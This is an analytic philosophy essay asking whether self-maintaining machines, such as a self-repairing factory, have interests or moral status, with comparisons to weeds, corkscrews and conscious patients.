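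If ends come from selection, self-maintenance is irrelevant to whether a thing has interests. A corkscrew would have a good even though it maintains nothing, and exploding would apparently be good for a bomb. Some philosophers have therefore considered basing interests on self-maintenance instead, so that a part's function is whatever it does to help keep the system going. That would exclude the corkscrew and the bomb, but not a machine that really produced and maintained itself.

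On either account, the case that such a machine has interests would therefore be about as strong as the case that a weed does, though the accounts could differ on what the machine's interests were. If a self-repairing car factory wore out faster the more cars it made, making cars would be good for the factory on the selection account and bad for it on the self-maintenance account.

Moosavi thinks that both accounts fail because neither justifies moving from claims about causes to a conclusion about what is good. In an example from Mark Bedau, a stick floating down a river catches on a rock and creates a backwash that holds it there, but staying there does the stick no good. Defenders can reply that the stick has no parts that maintain one another. Justin Garson's counterexample is panic disorder. An attack makes a person watch anxiously for bodily sensations and avoid situations that might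 have shown the fear to be groundless. Both habits help the disorder continue, yet doctors don't think that either is doing its proper job. Defenders could reply that the person's body, not the disorder, produces the parts.

Moosavi proposes that calling something a function already assumes that someone or something benefits. People benefit from a corkscrew's spiral, while a tree benefits from its own roots, so if everybody died, the roots would still have a function but the spiral would not. This separates trees from corkscrews quite well, but it is less helpful with a machine that went on repairing itself after everybody had died, because we would have to know whether the machine could benefit before we could say that its repair arm had a function. Moosavi accepts that the argument can't independently establish which things have interests.

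### Standing for machines or trouble for weeds

A machine with interests may still have no moral claim on us, because having interests may not be enough for one. *A Framework for Grounding the Moral Status of Intelligent Machines* comes close to accepting that it is enough. The framework gives anything with a good of its own a moral status between minimal and significant, and only beings that can feel can rank higher. Together with Basl and Sandler's argument, it would give a corkscrew at least minimal moral status.

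Basl argues that having a good of its own isn't enough to give a thing moral status, because corkscrews and computers have a good of their own but obviously have no moral status. He concludes that weeds have none either. To support his view of artefacts, he imagines the last woman on Earth deciding whether to destroy her remaining artefacts before she dies, and he thinks destroying them wouldn't be wrong. Moosavi objects that this could be because artefacts have no interests or because their interests don't matter, and that Basl doesn't adequately explain why such interests would never matter.

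The argument that selection gives a corkscrew a moral claim on us if it gives a weed one weakens biocentrism more than it helps machines. We are much surer that a corkscrew has no claim than that a weed has one, so it makes more sense to give up the weed's claim than to accept the corkscrew's. If biocentrists replaced selection with self-maintenance as a better basis for moral claims, they would still have to give a weed and a machine that maintained itself in the same way equal treatment. But that would give the machine very little protection, since most people will kill a weed just to tidy a path.

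Dunnington mentions that biocentrists could base moral status on something other than a thing's good, or on its having been chosen by God for some purpose. These alternatives might allow a weed to have moral status, but a machine would not gain it by maintaining itself.

### A patient and a factory

A patient in intensive care can be awake and in pain while machines breathe for her, feed her and clean her blood, and staff look after the machines. Her pain is bad for her, although she does almost nothing to keep herself alive. A conscious being therefore doesn't have to be self-sufficient, and its interests don't depend on how much of its own upkeep it does. Her case is consistent with Seth's view, because her cells still produce themselves. He also mentions brain organoids, small pieces of brain tissue grown in a laboratory. They are alive but have no body to look after, and he leaves open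 whether they could be conscious.

Suppose technicians used tiny machines to replace every worn-out molecule in a woman's brain with an identical one. Her neurons would still burn sugar and fire as before, but they would depend on the technicians for new parts instead of making their own. If she stayed conscious, consciousness wouldn't require self-production.

Seth could deny that the woman would stay conscious. He discusses a similar thought experiment, in which silicon parts replace a person's neurons one by one, and cites Ned Block's objection that it begs the question to assume the person's experience stays the same. He also argues that silicon parts would behave differently from living ones, but that reply doesn't work here because the woman's neurons have the same material and activity as before. Anyone who thinks her experience would fade has to say that a molecule's origin matters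 even when it doesn't affect what the molecule does. Seth might say instead that the cells' living activity, such as burning sugar, is what matters, but then he would have given up the requirement of self-production. The case can't prove that she would stay conscious, but it does show that there is little reason to think self-production by itself would make the difference.

Suppose a factory digs its own ore, makes all its own parts and repairs itself long after its builders have gone, and that nothing in it has any experience. Seth can allow this, since he thinks there can be life without consciousness. Then a flood stops the factory for good. It has clearly failed in one sense, because its pumps and repair arms no longer do what kept it running. But it doesn't suffer, and it loses nothing it would have enjoyed. If the flood is still bad for the factory, it is bad in a sense that seems to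 give nobody a reason to save the factory for its own sake.

Most people would probably not object if Basl's last woman switched off the factory because it was noisy. Many would be more troubled if she burned down a forest, even one with no animals left. Self-maintenance can't explain the difference, since the forest and the factory both maintain themselves. Perhaps we value the forest's beauty or its long history. Our reactions could also be unreliable, because they depend on how much a thing looks like something that feels. Seth expects that people will soon be unable to help feeling that some AI systems are conscious, whatever they believe. He warns that caring about systems that feel nothing would take attention and resources away from people and animals, while ignoring systems that seem to have feelings might make us more callous.

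The last woman could check whether the factory maintained itself by watching it replace a bearing, but that wouldn't tell her whether switching it off would end anyone's experience. If Seth is right, the repairs would remove one reason for thinking that the factory has no experience, but she would still need some evidence that it does.
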